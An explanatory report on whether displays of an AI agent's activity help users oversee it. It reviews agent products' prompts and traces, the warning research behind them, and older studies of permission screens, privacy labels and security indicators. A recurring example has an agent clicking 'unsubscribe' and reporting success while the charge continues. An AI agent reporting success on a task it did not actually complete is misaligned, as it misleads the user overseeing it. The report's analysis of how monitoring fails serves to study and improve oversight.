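# Does showing users what an AI agent is doing improve their oversight of it?

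## What showing an agent's actions is supposed to achieve

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicking, running commands or sending messages. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model joined to ordinary software that lets it call and run outside tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, is stricter. It includes only systems that work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by choosing their own steps (in practice, making at least three tool calls without help), change things in their environment, and cope with vague instructions.

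An AI agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so makers show users some of what it is doing as a means of oversight. In this report, a "display" is anything a product shows the user about what the agent is doing, will do or has done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A display helps directly with monitoring, but it reduces harm only if a useful intervention follows.

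### Five things a product can show

Suppose a user has two subscriptions from one publisher, a newspaper and a puzzle app, and the receipts for both are in her email. She tells an agent to cancel the puzzle app. The agent has to find a receipt, follow its link to the publisher's site, pick the right subscription and confirm. It might cancel the newspaper instead. Or it might click "unsubscribe" in a marketing email, which stops the emails but not the monthly charge, and then report success.

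The least a user could see is an activity indicator, a small passive signal that the agent is working. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Chrome marks the tab the agent is using with a glow and a badge showing a cursor and a sparkle.

A permission prompt stops the agent's work until the user answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a prompt that lets the user allow everything on the website, allow the action once, or deny it.

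Some agents show users a proposed plan before starting work. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check the plan for misunderstandings and then click to begin. In the older of Anthropic's two side panels, the agent also names the websites it will use and the approach it will take.

During the work she may get a live view of the pages as the agent handles them, or a trace, which is a step-by-step record of its actions and stated reasons. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes a product with both and a switch between them. (OpenAI has since withdrawn that product; OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now sends people to a successor, ChatGPT Work.)

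Last comes a final summary: the puzzle subscription is cancelled, here is a screenshot.

Products vary a good deal in how much of this they offer. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 products they surveyed and summarized reasoning in 6 more. Five had a "watch mode" for supervising critical actions in real time. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously had none documented. The survey relied on public documents and demos and did not test how the agents behaved, so some products may have features that those sources don't show.

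Agent makers make strong claims about these features. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control", and cited permission requests and the ability to interrupt the agent, take over or stop it. Google tells users of its browser agent that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk", and holds them responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

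Users also want to see what an agent is doing, but they admit there is a limit to how much they would watch. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Apple, sorts the design choices into 21 subcategories under four headings: the user's request (7), the explanation of the agent's activity (6), the user's control over the agent (4), and the user's understanding of what the agent can do and access (4). The researchers drew these from nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and refined them with eight practitioners. They then ran sessions with 20 employees of a large technology company, in which a researcher in another room secretly played the agent while it shopped online or booked a holiday rental. On some tasks the supposed agent got stuck in a loop, chose the wrong option, or began moving towards making a purchase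 or talking to a stranger.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted the agent's actions always visible on the screen, and one liked the "perception" of human control this gave. They generally agreed, though, that they were unlikely to monitor an agent in full detail because doing so would save little time. One remarked that an interrupt button is not enough if nobody is watching the screen. Many preferred a progress signal, brief reports with detail on request, and a halt before anything irreversible. This is evidence about the preferences of people who already knew something about agents. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether any display helped anyone catch a mistake, and they explicitly decline to rank designs as good or bad.

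### Six premises

Suppose the agent is one click away from cancelling a newspaper subscription the user wants to keep. The display can help the user prevent this only if all of the following are true.

1. The display is accurate. If the agent has selected the newspaper, the screen shows the newspaper.
2. The user notices it. She may well be in another window; that is rather the point of having an agent.
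3. She understands it. The publisher's page might call the newspaper "Daily Access", and she has to know what that refers to.
4. She judges the action correctly. She sees that this is not what she asked for, and she does not balk at harmless steps such as opening last year's receipt.
5. She can act in time, which takes a control that works and a moment in which to use it.
6. All this still holds at the hundredth display, after ninety-nine that gave her no reason to object.

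Researchers who study warnings have worked with chains like this for decades. The standard one is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with product labels and safety signs in mind. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes its stages, any of which can block the ones after it. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must turn attention to it, keep attention on it, understand and remember it, hold beliefs and attitudes that favor heeding it, feel motivated to do so, and finally change their behavior.

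*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) adapted C-HIP to computer security, where a system often depends on a person to perform a critical step. Cranor added the receiver's capabilities because she had seen failures in which designers asked people to do things they could not do. She also added interference, because an attacker or a technical fault can block or fake the message. The accuracy premise comes from this second addition. Her framework places every message on a scale from passive to active, with the glowing tab near the passive end and a prompt that blocks the task at the active end. It also includes habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated signal.

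Cranor's paper offers two reasons not to read too much into the chain. She meant it as a checklist and warns that people may skip or repeat steps, and her first recommendation is to let software decide wherever it can do so better than a person. Agent makers have partly done this. In the newer side panel of Anthropic's browser agent, Claude by default reviews each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and consults the user only when needed.

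The fourth premise, correct judgment, matters more for agents than it does in the warning models, because a trace requires more judgment from users than a warning does. By the time a warning appears, a person or program has already decided that there is a hazard. Cranor observes that when a system detects the hazard itself, users may not need to work out whether the message applies to their situation. A trace lists the agent's actions without marking which are hazardous. Most of them are proper, and the user has to find any that aren't.

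### What happens when the rates multiply

Some arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. The rates here are invented, purely to show how a chain behaves. Assume the display is accurate. Half of users notice it, half of those understand it, 60% of those judge the action rightly, and 80% of those act in time. The share of bad actions that users stop is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12.

Eighty-eight bad actions in a hundred go through, though no single rate looks hopeless. The table shows what different improvements would buy.

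| Invented scenario | Noticed | Understood | Judged rightly | Acted on | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Everyone who judges rightly acts in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Much better judgment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Everyone notices | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Every rate rises by 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
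| Noticing collapses after many displays | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

An indicator that every user noticed would double the share of bad actions stopped, but 76 out of 100 would still get through. A modest improvement in every factor would help about as much. The product also can't exceed its lowest factor, so while half of users don't notice the indicator, better wording or stop buttons can't raise the total above 0.5. An experiment that finds a new badge easier to see therefore shows an improvement in only one factor, and the effect on oversight could be small.

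This calculation is easy to misuse, though. Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one is measured among the people who got through the previous step. If separate studies measure noticing and understanding among users in general, the same careful users may do both. With complete overlap, the first two factors together give 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the final figure is 0.24. Users may also get several chances to catch the error. If a plan, a prompt, a trace and a summary each had an independent 0.12 chance of exposing it, together they would expose it about 40% of the time. In practice the chances are hardly independent, since a user who is cooking dinner misses both the prompt and the trace. The summary also arrives only after the newspaper has gone.

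### Catching errors, crying wolf and feeling sure

The chain deals only with bad actions. To find out whether a display improves judgment, a researcher also has to measure how people respond to good ones. The hit rate is the share of bad actions or wrong results that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or right results that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A user who denies every request has a perfect hit rate, but she also blocks the harmless actions the agent needs to take to cancel her subscription. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the general point that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious.

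Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that supplies these terms, combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells bad from good, called sensitivity, and a measure of how readily they reject, called the criterion:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In another invented case, a user with a plain display stops 75% of bad actions and 25% of harmless ones, which gives d′ = 1.35 and c = 0. A more alarming display raises her hits to 90% and her false alarms to 50%, so d′ is now 1.28 and c is −0.64. A negative c means she is inclined to reject actions. She catches more errors because she rejects more actions overall, not because she has become better at recognizing errors. That may be worthwhile when errors are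 serious, but it is a different benefit from understanding what the agent is doing.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived, behavioral and effective oversight, and measures all three in programmers working with a coding agent. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they have checked the agent, which a questionnaire can measure. Behavioral oversight is the checking that can be observed, such as opening files, running tests or asking questions. Effective oversight is whether the checking found and fixed what was wrong.

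In the subscription task, a user can have perceived, behavioral or effective oversight with little or none of the other two. If she reads "your subscription has been cancelled", feels certain that she has kept an eye on things, and closes the tab without checking which subscription it was, she has little more than perceived oversight. If she uneasily opens six receipts and scrolls through the whole trace but never compares the product name on the confirmation page with the one she had in mind, an observer would record plenty of behavioral oversight, but she would still lose her newspaper subscription. If she barely looks and knows it, but happens to notice the words "Daily Access" in time to press stop, her oversight is effective despite very little checking and no confidence. A survey that asks people whether a display made them feel in control measures only perceived oversight.

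### How far a phone permission screen is a fair comparison

Much of the older evidence about displays comes from phones, including a well-known 2012 study of Android users. Whether it applies to agents depends on how similar the two situations are. On the surface they are very similar, because in both a short text interrupts someone who wants to get on with something and offers a button to allow and a button to refuse. According to Michael and Roesner, some research proposals for agents copy the phone's choice of "Always", "Once" or "Never". One of Cheng and colleagues' participants also compared an agent's access to data to an app's request for folders and contacts.

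A phone permission lets an app do something, such as read the contacts, at any time and for any purpose, whereas an agent takes particular actions, each of which can be right or wrong for the task. Some agent products also offer a button that allows everything on a site, which works like a phone permission. That button would not help the user in the example, because both of her subscriptions are on the same site. Anthropic's fixed rules would not obviously help her either. They prohibit some actions in every mode, such as permanently deleting emails, and require explicit permission for others, such as granting authorizations, but cancelling a subscription is on neither list. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that a permission system should treat the limits on an agent separately from the content of the user's request. Its participants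 also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

Agents also ask for permission far more often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group had to allow or deny each of 18 agent actions in a session of about 15 minutes that simulated a day of email, calendar and travel. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial products in May and June 2026 and found that four relied at least some of the time on frequent requests for a decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people continually reassess their trust in an agent when deciding whether to grant it permission, and are significantly less willing to do so after it has made a mistake.

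Displays of an agent's actions also differ from phone permission requests because they concern a task the user set herself. Someone installing a flashlight app has no particular view on whether it should read the phone's identity number, and little basis for forming one. Someone who asked an agent to get rid of a puzzle app knows better than anyone that the newspaper should stay. Cranor treats a security message as typically a distraction from the user's primary task. A display about an agent concerns that primary task, which should make people more able and more willing to use it. However, the user delegated the task so that she could think about something else, and every refusal delays the result she is waiting for. Phone research can be a fair guide to how often people notice a request, understand it and keep reading after many repetitions, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they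 can tell that a click does not match what they asked for.

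## How many people read and understand permission screens

The best-known figures on whether people notice and understand a display come from *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), a study of the screen that Android phones then showed before installing an app. After pressing "Download", users saw a list of what the app would be able to access, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Android did not show the list again, though users could look it up in the settings.

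### Two studies of Android users

Felt and colleagues ran an internet survey in September 2011 and a laboratory study a month later, so that they could check the results against each other. They recruited survey respondents through advertisements inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offered a free music download, and kept 308 valid responses. Asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% of respondents ticked "permissions". That figure could be too high, because people like to report being careful, or too low, because some may read the screen without knowing the word "permissions".

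For the laboratory study, interviewers met 25 Android users in a coffee shop. They introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. They asked each person to install a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud, and after the permissions page had passed, they asked what had been on it. One person had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten (42%) had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten (42%) did not know that the page listed permissions. Two of this last group had mistaken the page for terms of use. With only 24 people, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 5% to 37%), so its close match with the survey is partly luck, but both methods put the share who looked at permissions well below half.

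To test comprehension, the survey showed each respondent three permission warnings from a set of eleven. For each warning, respondents ticked what the permission would let an app do, choosing from four options plus "none of these" and "I don't know". An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. The table lists all eleven questions with the wrong option ticked most often for each, excluding "none of these".

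| Warning text | Right options | Most common wrong option | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar events | Read your calendar | Add events, or send texts (11% each) | 45.5% |
| Change network connectivity | Turn WiFi on or off | Send information to the app's server (19%) | 39.4% |
| Prevent phone from sleeping | Keep the screen on; drain the battery | Send texts, or delete contacts (5% each) | 33.3% |
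| Read SMS or MMS (first version) | Read texts you've received | Read emails you've received (38%) | 31.2% |
| Directly call phone numbers | Place phone calls | Charge purchases to your credit card (32%) | 19.3% |
| Modify/delete SD card contents | Read other apps' files; change them | See who you have called (16%) | 15.2% |
| Read contact data | Read your contacts; read your call history | Delete your contacts (10%) | 12.8% |
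| Full Internet access | Send information to the app's server; load advertisements | Read your texts (12%) | 11.0% |
| Take pictures | All four options | None possible | 9.7% |
| Read phone state and identity | Read your phone number; track you across apps | See who you have called (43%) | 4.7% |
| Read SMS or MMS (second version) | Read texts you've sent; read texts you've received | Send texts (18%) | 0% |

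Of the 302 people who answered three questions, eight got all of them right, which is the 3% that later papers quote. The marking was strict, so the other 97% may still have understood part of what the screens meant. Someone who knew that an app could read the texts she received, but did not tick the option for texts she sent, scored nothing on that question. On average, people got 21% of the questions right, and 53% of all answers included at least one right option. The researchers made a mistake on the camera question themselves. They discovered afterwards that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which made all four options correct.

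Still, some of the mistakes were serious. Nearly a third of the people asked about the phone call permission thought it would let an app charge purchases to their credit card. The line "Directly call phone numbers" appeared under a much larger heading, "Services that cost you money", and the researchers suspected that many people had relied on the heading.

The laboratory study supports that suspicion. Felt and colleagues asked participants to explain, in their own words, the permissions of an app they had recently used. The average participant explained 39% correctly. In 29% of cases the explanation was too broad, and the researchers traced all but three of those to the headings above the permissions. One participant saw "Personal Information" above the contacts permission and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

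The researchers then asked the 25 participants whether their app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing. Eleven wrongly thought that the app could, and six of them said that another permission, such as access to the network or to phone calls, allowed it. One of the eleven had done some Android programming but did not know whether texting needed its own permission. These mistakes are hard to blame on carelessness, because Android had 134 permissions and people can't conclude anything from a missing permission unless they know it exists.

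Six of the 25 laboratory participants explained at least 70% of the permissions correctly, and five of those six had looked at permissions during the task or before it. The screen could plausibly help those five, a fifth of the sample. Two of them had cancelled an installation over permissions. In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have done so at some point, but only five laboratory participants could give details when interviewers asked. Two of the people who gave details scored very poorly on comprehension, so people sometimes act on a screen that they don't understand.

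Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority might be enough to protect other users if they warn them in reviews. Nearly all the laboratory participants read reviews before installing, and six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Reviews make sense for apps because everyone who installs the same app sees the same list of permissions. They would help much less with an agent's individual actions, because a mistake such as cancelling the wrong subscription happens once, in one person's account, and no earlier customer can have reviewed it.

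Patrick Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users for *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012) and reported that people generally viewed and read permission screens but did not understand them. Many also believed that the app store tested apps and rejected dangerous ones, although Google did no such review at the time, according to Felt and colleagues. The two studies agree about understanding, but the finding on reading seems to contradict the 17%. However, the interviews did not measure attention during an ordinary installation, and an interviewer's presence gives people a good reason to read.

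### Browser extensions

In *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) surveyed 353 people who used browser extensions, which are small programs that run inside a web browser, such as ad blockers and password managers. The respondents were fairly young and well educated, and most lived in the European Union. When shown Chrome's permission dialog, 35% of them recalled seeing one like it, 28% said they had not, and the rest could not remember.

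Survey respondents judged whether it was technically possible for an extension to do each of ten things. All ten were possible, though some needed a companion program or a further step by the user. Most respondents knew that an extension could block a web page (84%) or replace advertisements (69%). Just over half (54%) knew that it could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. Fewer than a third thought it could change the password of a social media account.

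Before those scenarios, the researchers asked the same people, 85% of whom used ad blockers, whether an installed ad blocker could read the passwords people use on websites. About one in ten said yes (the paper prints both 41 people and 9%, which don't match), 40% said no, and half did not know. The right answer was about five times as common when the scenarios asked about nearly the same capability in "the browser extension" instead of in a familiar product that people think of as harmless.

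Kariryaa and colleagues think that people learn what extensions can do from the ones they use. Users know that a password manager handles passwords, but don't realize that an ad blocker has similar access. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly reports that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. Using a product is a poor way to learn about access that it has but rarely uses visibly.

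Reading a dialog helped a little. Each participant saw the Chrome, Firefox or Safari version and judged the scenarios again. The researchers scored answers to five scenarios that the permissions directly allowed: +1 for "possible", −1 for "not possible" and 0 for "don't know", so scores could range from −5 to 5. The average was 1.69 before anyone saw a dialog. Afterwards, people who saw Chrome's dialog averaged 2.60, compared with 2.16 for Firefox's and 1.29 for Safari's. Even after seeing a dialog, 30% of participants scored zero or less.

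Safari's result is surprising because its warning was the most concrete. It said the extension could read sensitive information, "including passwords, phone numbers and credit cards", while Chrome's said only that it could "read and change all your data". People who saw Safari's version did about as well on the password scenario but worse on the others, apparently because the examples narrowed their idea of what the access was for.

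The right answer to all five scenarios was "possible", so anyone who became suspicious of everything would get full marks. Some of the improvement after Chrome's dialog may come from greater suspicion rather than better understanding, and the survey had no impossible scenario to distinguish the two.

There is little newer research on this question. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) still cites Kariryaa and colleagues for what users generally understand about extensions. Other recent work studies extension developers. *I have no idea how to make it safer* (2025) found in interviews with 21 of them that they often recognized the risks but lacked the knowledge or resources to protect users properly.

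### App-store privacy labels

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. A label is a standard summary of the data an app collects. It appears on the app's download page, so people can see it before they decide to install, which fixes one fault of the old Android screen.

Few people seem to have noticed app privacy labels. For *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), Lin, Birrell and colleagues interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users in the United States. Only one of the Android users and five of the iPhone users recalled ever having seen a label. At the start of the interviews, two of the 24 mentioned labels when asked where they would look to learn what data an app collects. After about an hour on the subject, 23 said they would look at labels in future, but that was probably more an effect of the interview than a sign of what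 they would do when they next downloaded an app.

Some users also misunderstood the privacy labels. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which iPhone users misread basic terms such as "Data Used to Track You". In their own interviews, eight of the 24 participants thought Apple or Google wrote the labels, but each app's developer writes them. Google's label hides the purpose of each kind of data until the user taps on it, and most people missed important information there. *We Need a Standard* (2025) cites studies that found Apple's labels hard to locate and sometimes misleading.

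Google's label addresses the problem of absent permissions by stating explicitly when an app shares no data with other companies. Apple's label omits the category instead, and Lin and colleagues found that Android users noticed the explicit statement more readily. But Google doesn't count all transfers as "shared", including some data sent to service providers, and what the definitions left out surprised most Android users. At the time of the interviews, Tumblr's Android label stated that it shared no data with third parties, while its iPhone label listed four categories of data used to track people. Google's and Apple's definitions may explain the difference, but few people would guess that from either label.

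The format still makes a difference. An earlier "nutrition label" for privacy, which Kelley and colleagues first proposed in 2009, helped people find information about a website's data practices faster and more accurately than an ordinary privacy policy did. But privacy policies are easy to improve on, and a label can be clearer than one and still leave most readers confused.

### Comprehension rates side by side

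| Study | Year published | Sample | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues, survey | 2012 | 302 Android users | What do these three permissions allow? (all three right) | 3% |
| Felt and colleagues, survey | 2012 | 906 answers from the same people | What does this permission allow? (entirely right) | 21% |
| Felt and colleagues, survey | 2012 | The same 906 answers | What does this permission allow? (at least one right option) | 53% |
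| Felt and colleagues, laboratory | 2012 | 25 Android users | Explain each permission of an app you use | 39% on average |
| Felt and colleagues, laboratory | 2012 | The same 25 people | Can this app send texts without your knowledge? | 36% |
| Kariryaa and colleagues | 2021 | 353 extension users, before seeing a dialog | Can an extension read and store your passwords? | 54% |
| Kariryaa and colleagues | 2021 | The same 353 people, before seeing a dialog | Can your ad blocker read your passwords? | About 10% |
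| Lin and colleagues | 2023 | 24 phone users | Who writes an app's privacy label? | At most 67% |

Averaging the last column would be misleading. The three survey rows from Felt and colleagues use the same answers and range from 3% to 53% only because the answers were marked differently. The chance of guessing correctly also varies. Someone who ticked options at random would get a survey question entirely right about once in 16 tries, but would be right about half the time on whether an app can send texts, so 36% on that question is a worse result than 21% on the survey. Some questions tested a particular line on a screen, and others tested general knowledge with no screen in view. The samples differ too, and none represents phone or browser users as a whole.

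Comparisons within a study are more informative because they don't depend on the sample or the marking. One example is the gap between "an extension" and "your ad blocker". Another comes from the Android survey, where people who said they had looked at permissions got 30% of the questions right, against 19% for everyone else. Attention was associated with better understanding, but even the people who said they had looked got most of the questions wrong.

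### Why understanding is so poor

People misunderstand permissions partly because of the wording. In a quarter of their attempts, laboratory participants in Felt and colleagues' study read a permission aloud and then could not explain it at all. They did better when the words were familiar from ordinary computing. For example, 68% fully explained internet access, but none of the 20 people who saw "Read phone state and identity" could fully explain it. Simpler words alone would not have solved the problem, because even the simple headings "Personal Information" and "Phone Calls" misled many people.

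Android's warnings also listed what an app could access but not why it needed that access. A user who sees "Full Internet access" has to work out whether the app will fetch the news or send her contacts to an advertiser. Felt and colleagues recommended naming the risk instead, for example "use your data plan", and giving developers space to justify each request. I expect this would help, but their results suggest it wouldn't be enough. They had predicted that people would understand permissions better for an app they already used, where the purpose is easier to guess, but comprehension was still low.

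Users who objected to one permission also had to give up the whole app, so they had little reason to study the list. Other researchers proposed letting people grant permissions one by one. Felt and colleagues advised against this until comprehension improved, arguing that people who can't tell what a permission does gain no real control from being able to grant it separately.

The permissions also appeared too late, after the user had picked the app and pressed "Download". Timing was probably not the main fault, though, because privacy labels appear before the user decides, and most of Lin and colleagues' participants had never noticed one. Google dropped the install-time screen for most sensitive permissions in Android 6.0, released in 2015, and apps now ask when they need something such as the camera.

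*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* explains why an install-time permission list suits agents even less well than apps. To write such a list, a developer has to know in advance what the software will need, but an agent's behavior depends on what it encounters while it works. Chrome still shows this kind of list when someone installs an extension, and some extensions now contain AI agents.

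### Reading the install warning of an AI agent

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is one of them, with 12 million users according to the Chrome Web Store's *Claude* listing. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* sets out 15 permissions that the extension needs. Google's *Permissions*, a reference page for extension developers, gives the warning that each permission triggers. Eight of the 15 trigger none. The other seven can produce these lines:

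- Access the page debugger backend.
- Read and change all your data on all websites.
- Read your browsing history.
- View and manage your tab groups.
- Manage your downloads.
- Communicate with cooperating native applications.
- Display notifications.

The actual prompt may be shorter, because the browser omits a warning when another one already covers it, according to *Extension Permissions* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

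Suppose the user with the newspaper and the puzzle app reads every line before installing. The table compares what she can infer from the warning with what she could find in the listing and Anthropic's help pages.

| Her question | What she can infer from the warning | What other documents add |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read and change pages on my newspaper account? | Yes, as on any other site | Anthropic lets her limit access by website |
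| Will it click and type for me? | Only if she knows what a debugger can do | Yes, and it can take screenshots too |
| Can it start work at a set time? | Nothing | Yes, if she schedules a task |
| Will it ask before acting? | Nothing | It depends on the mode she chooses |
| Can it buy things? | Nothing rules it out | The permissions guide prohibits purchases, but the store listing says Claude asks first |
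| What kinds of data does the extension handle? | Potentially anything on a page | The listing names web history, personal communications and website content, among others |
| Will it cancel the puzzle app and leave the newspaper alone? | Nothing | Nothing |

The line about the debugger is probably the most important one for an agent, and it is also the most obscure. Anthropic explains that this permission lets Claude control the browser. Someone who doesn't know that could read the whole list and mistake the extension for one that only reads and edits pages, like an ad blocker. The "alarms" permission, which is used for scheduled tasks, triggers no warning, so even an expert could not learn about it from the prompt.

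Even a user who fully understood the install warning for Claude's extension would not learn from it how the agent behaves. OpenAI says the warning for the extension of its rival agent, Codex, may also include access to the debugger and to data on all websites. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), a blog post, adds tab groups and native applications. The two warnings are very similar, but the products' default behavior differs. Codex asks before using a website unless the user turns that off, while Claude's newer side panel starts in the automatic mode, in which it may take many steps without asking. If the user switches that panel to Anthropic's "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically, but the install warning remains the same.

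The rules can also change after installation. An older version of Anthropic's permissions guide let Claude permanently delete emails and files if the user gave explicit permission, and the current version prohibits it. That change restricted the agent further, but Chrome would not necessarily alert the user to a change that loosened the rules. When an update adds permissions, Chrome disables the extension and asks again only if the new permissions call for a warning that the user hasn't already accepted. An extension that could already control the browser could therefore gain the ability to run on a schedule without a new prompt.

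## Whether people notice lights, badges and live views

Most people didn't look at Android's old permission screen, even though they had to get past it to get the app they wanted. A glowing tab, a recording light or a live view of an agent's browser doesn't block users at all, so it only helps if they happen to look.

Users often miss these signals because they are looking at their main task, and the signal is small and sits at the edge of the screen or just above it. Some warnings are even harder to notice because they consist of a missing signal. Browsers used to show a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted and nothing when it wasn't, so users at risk had to notice that the padlock was missing.

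### Signals that go missing

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people notice that empty space. They recruited 67 people around Harvard University, mostly students, who all used the same bank, and gave them small online banking tasks. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts. The rest played a doctor with a test account, and about half of them read that the doctor worried about his password. Software altered the bank's pages so that each login looked more like a forgery than the one before.

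First the researchers removed the padlock and the "https" in the address bar, the two signs of an encrypted connection. All 63 people whose responses they could verify still typed in their passwords. Next they removed the picture each customer had chosen for the bank to show above the password box, and put up a maintenance notice with "maintenance" misspelled. The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in without the picture, but 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in anyway. Finally the researchers replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning, and 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts continued past it.

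The fall from 92% to 36% is weaker evidence for blocking warnings than it looks, because everyone saw the clues in the same order and had already had two reasons for suspicion by the third login. Schechter and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the clues. They also point out that the bank's instructions to check the picture may have drawn attention away from the padlock. Ignorance of the encryption signs doesn't fully explain the first result, because three participants who had logged in without them mentioned them in a questionnaire afterwards, while explaining their reaction to another clue.

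People using their own accounts behaved more securely overall than people playing a role. Most user studies of agents use pretend tasks, so they may underestimate how careful people are when they have something to lose.

Google later ran a much larger test on people during their ordinary browsing. At the time, Chrome showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had passed extra identity checks. For two weeks in January 2019, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid that name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who could see it, with millions of people in each group. On the affected sites, users submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45 per hundred page visits) as without it (43.49). They were also about as likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, and hiding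 the name did not make them leave pages sooner or download fewer files.

The name did attract some clicks. Users opened the information panel behind it on 0.25% of page visits when the name was shown and 0.02% when it wasn't, but they rarely did anything in the panel, and some of the clicks may have been accidental. One of the 20 most visited sites in the analysis also got somewhat fewer visits without the name.

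Every site in this experiment was genuine, so continuing harmed nobody. The result suggests that people don't rely on the name, but it doesn't show how many would fall for a fake. A survey in the same paper comes closer to measuring that. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com and asked them to identify the website. Although the address was visible, 85% answered Google and only 13% identified the site correctly. Six redesigned address bars, meant to draw attention to the address's real owner, made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Those who felt comfortable mostly cited the page's familiar look or their trust in Google.

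In the slides for their talk, Thompson and colleagues compare a "check engine" light with an "engine OK" light. Drivers have a fair chance of noticing a "check engine" light when it comes on. An "engine OK" light would be on during every normal journey, and few drivers would notice if it went out. In their paper, they recommend active warnings when something looks suspicious rather than passive signs that all is well.

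### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

The padlock marked a normal state rather than a problem, and Google eventually removed it from Chrome's address bar. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced the change in May 2023. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Chrome 117 would be the first version to replace it with a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings. The Chrome team, quoted by 9to5Google, explained that encryption had become normal and that nearly all phishing sites used it, so they displayed the padlock too. The team added that only 11% of people in its research had understood precisely what the icon meant.

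That figure comes from *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), which surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. The marking was strict, as it was for the Android permission questions. The 11% said only that the padlock meant a secure connection. Another 59% gave that meaning but added something the padlock doesn't indicate, such as that the website itself is secure, and 30% missed the right meaning. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports that only 5% of adults in the United Kingdom understand it.

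The same survey contains the best evidence that some people notice a missing signal. Respondents saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, the tune icon or no icon, and explained how they had judged its trustworthiness. When the padlock was there, 44% mentioned it. When the researchers removed it, 26% mentioned that it was missing. Of those people, 17% said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 61% of the others.

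This result is very different from that of the bank study, in which nobody withheld a password because the padlock was missing. The most likely reason is that the survey told people to assess the shop's security, while the bank's customers had a task to finish. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warn that a survey prompts people to think about the padlock more than they would while browsing.

It's also doubtful that noticing the padlock would have protected these respondents. Among those who saw it, 89% of those who mentioned it would have continued with the order, compared with 63% of those who didn't. The shop in the picture was legitimate, so those who backed out were rejecting something harmless. On a phishing site with a padlock, trusting the padlock would work against them.

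### Lights that come on

A light that comes on should be easier to notice than one that is missing. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested the light beside a laptop's webcam in *Somebody's Watching Me?*. They had 98 people use a laptop to read, write an essay, play a game or watch a video. At a random moment, they switched the webcam on for ten seconds, which lit a small blue light next to the lens. The participants then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam came on again. Afterwards, they described anything unexpected that had happened, then picked events from a list.

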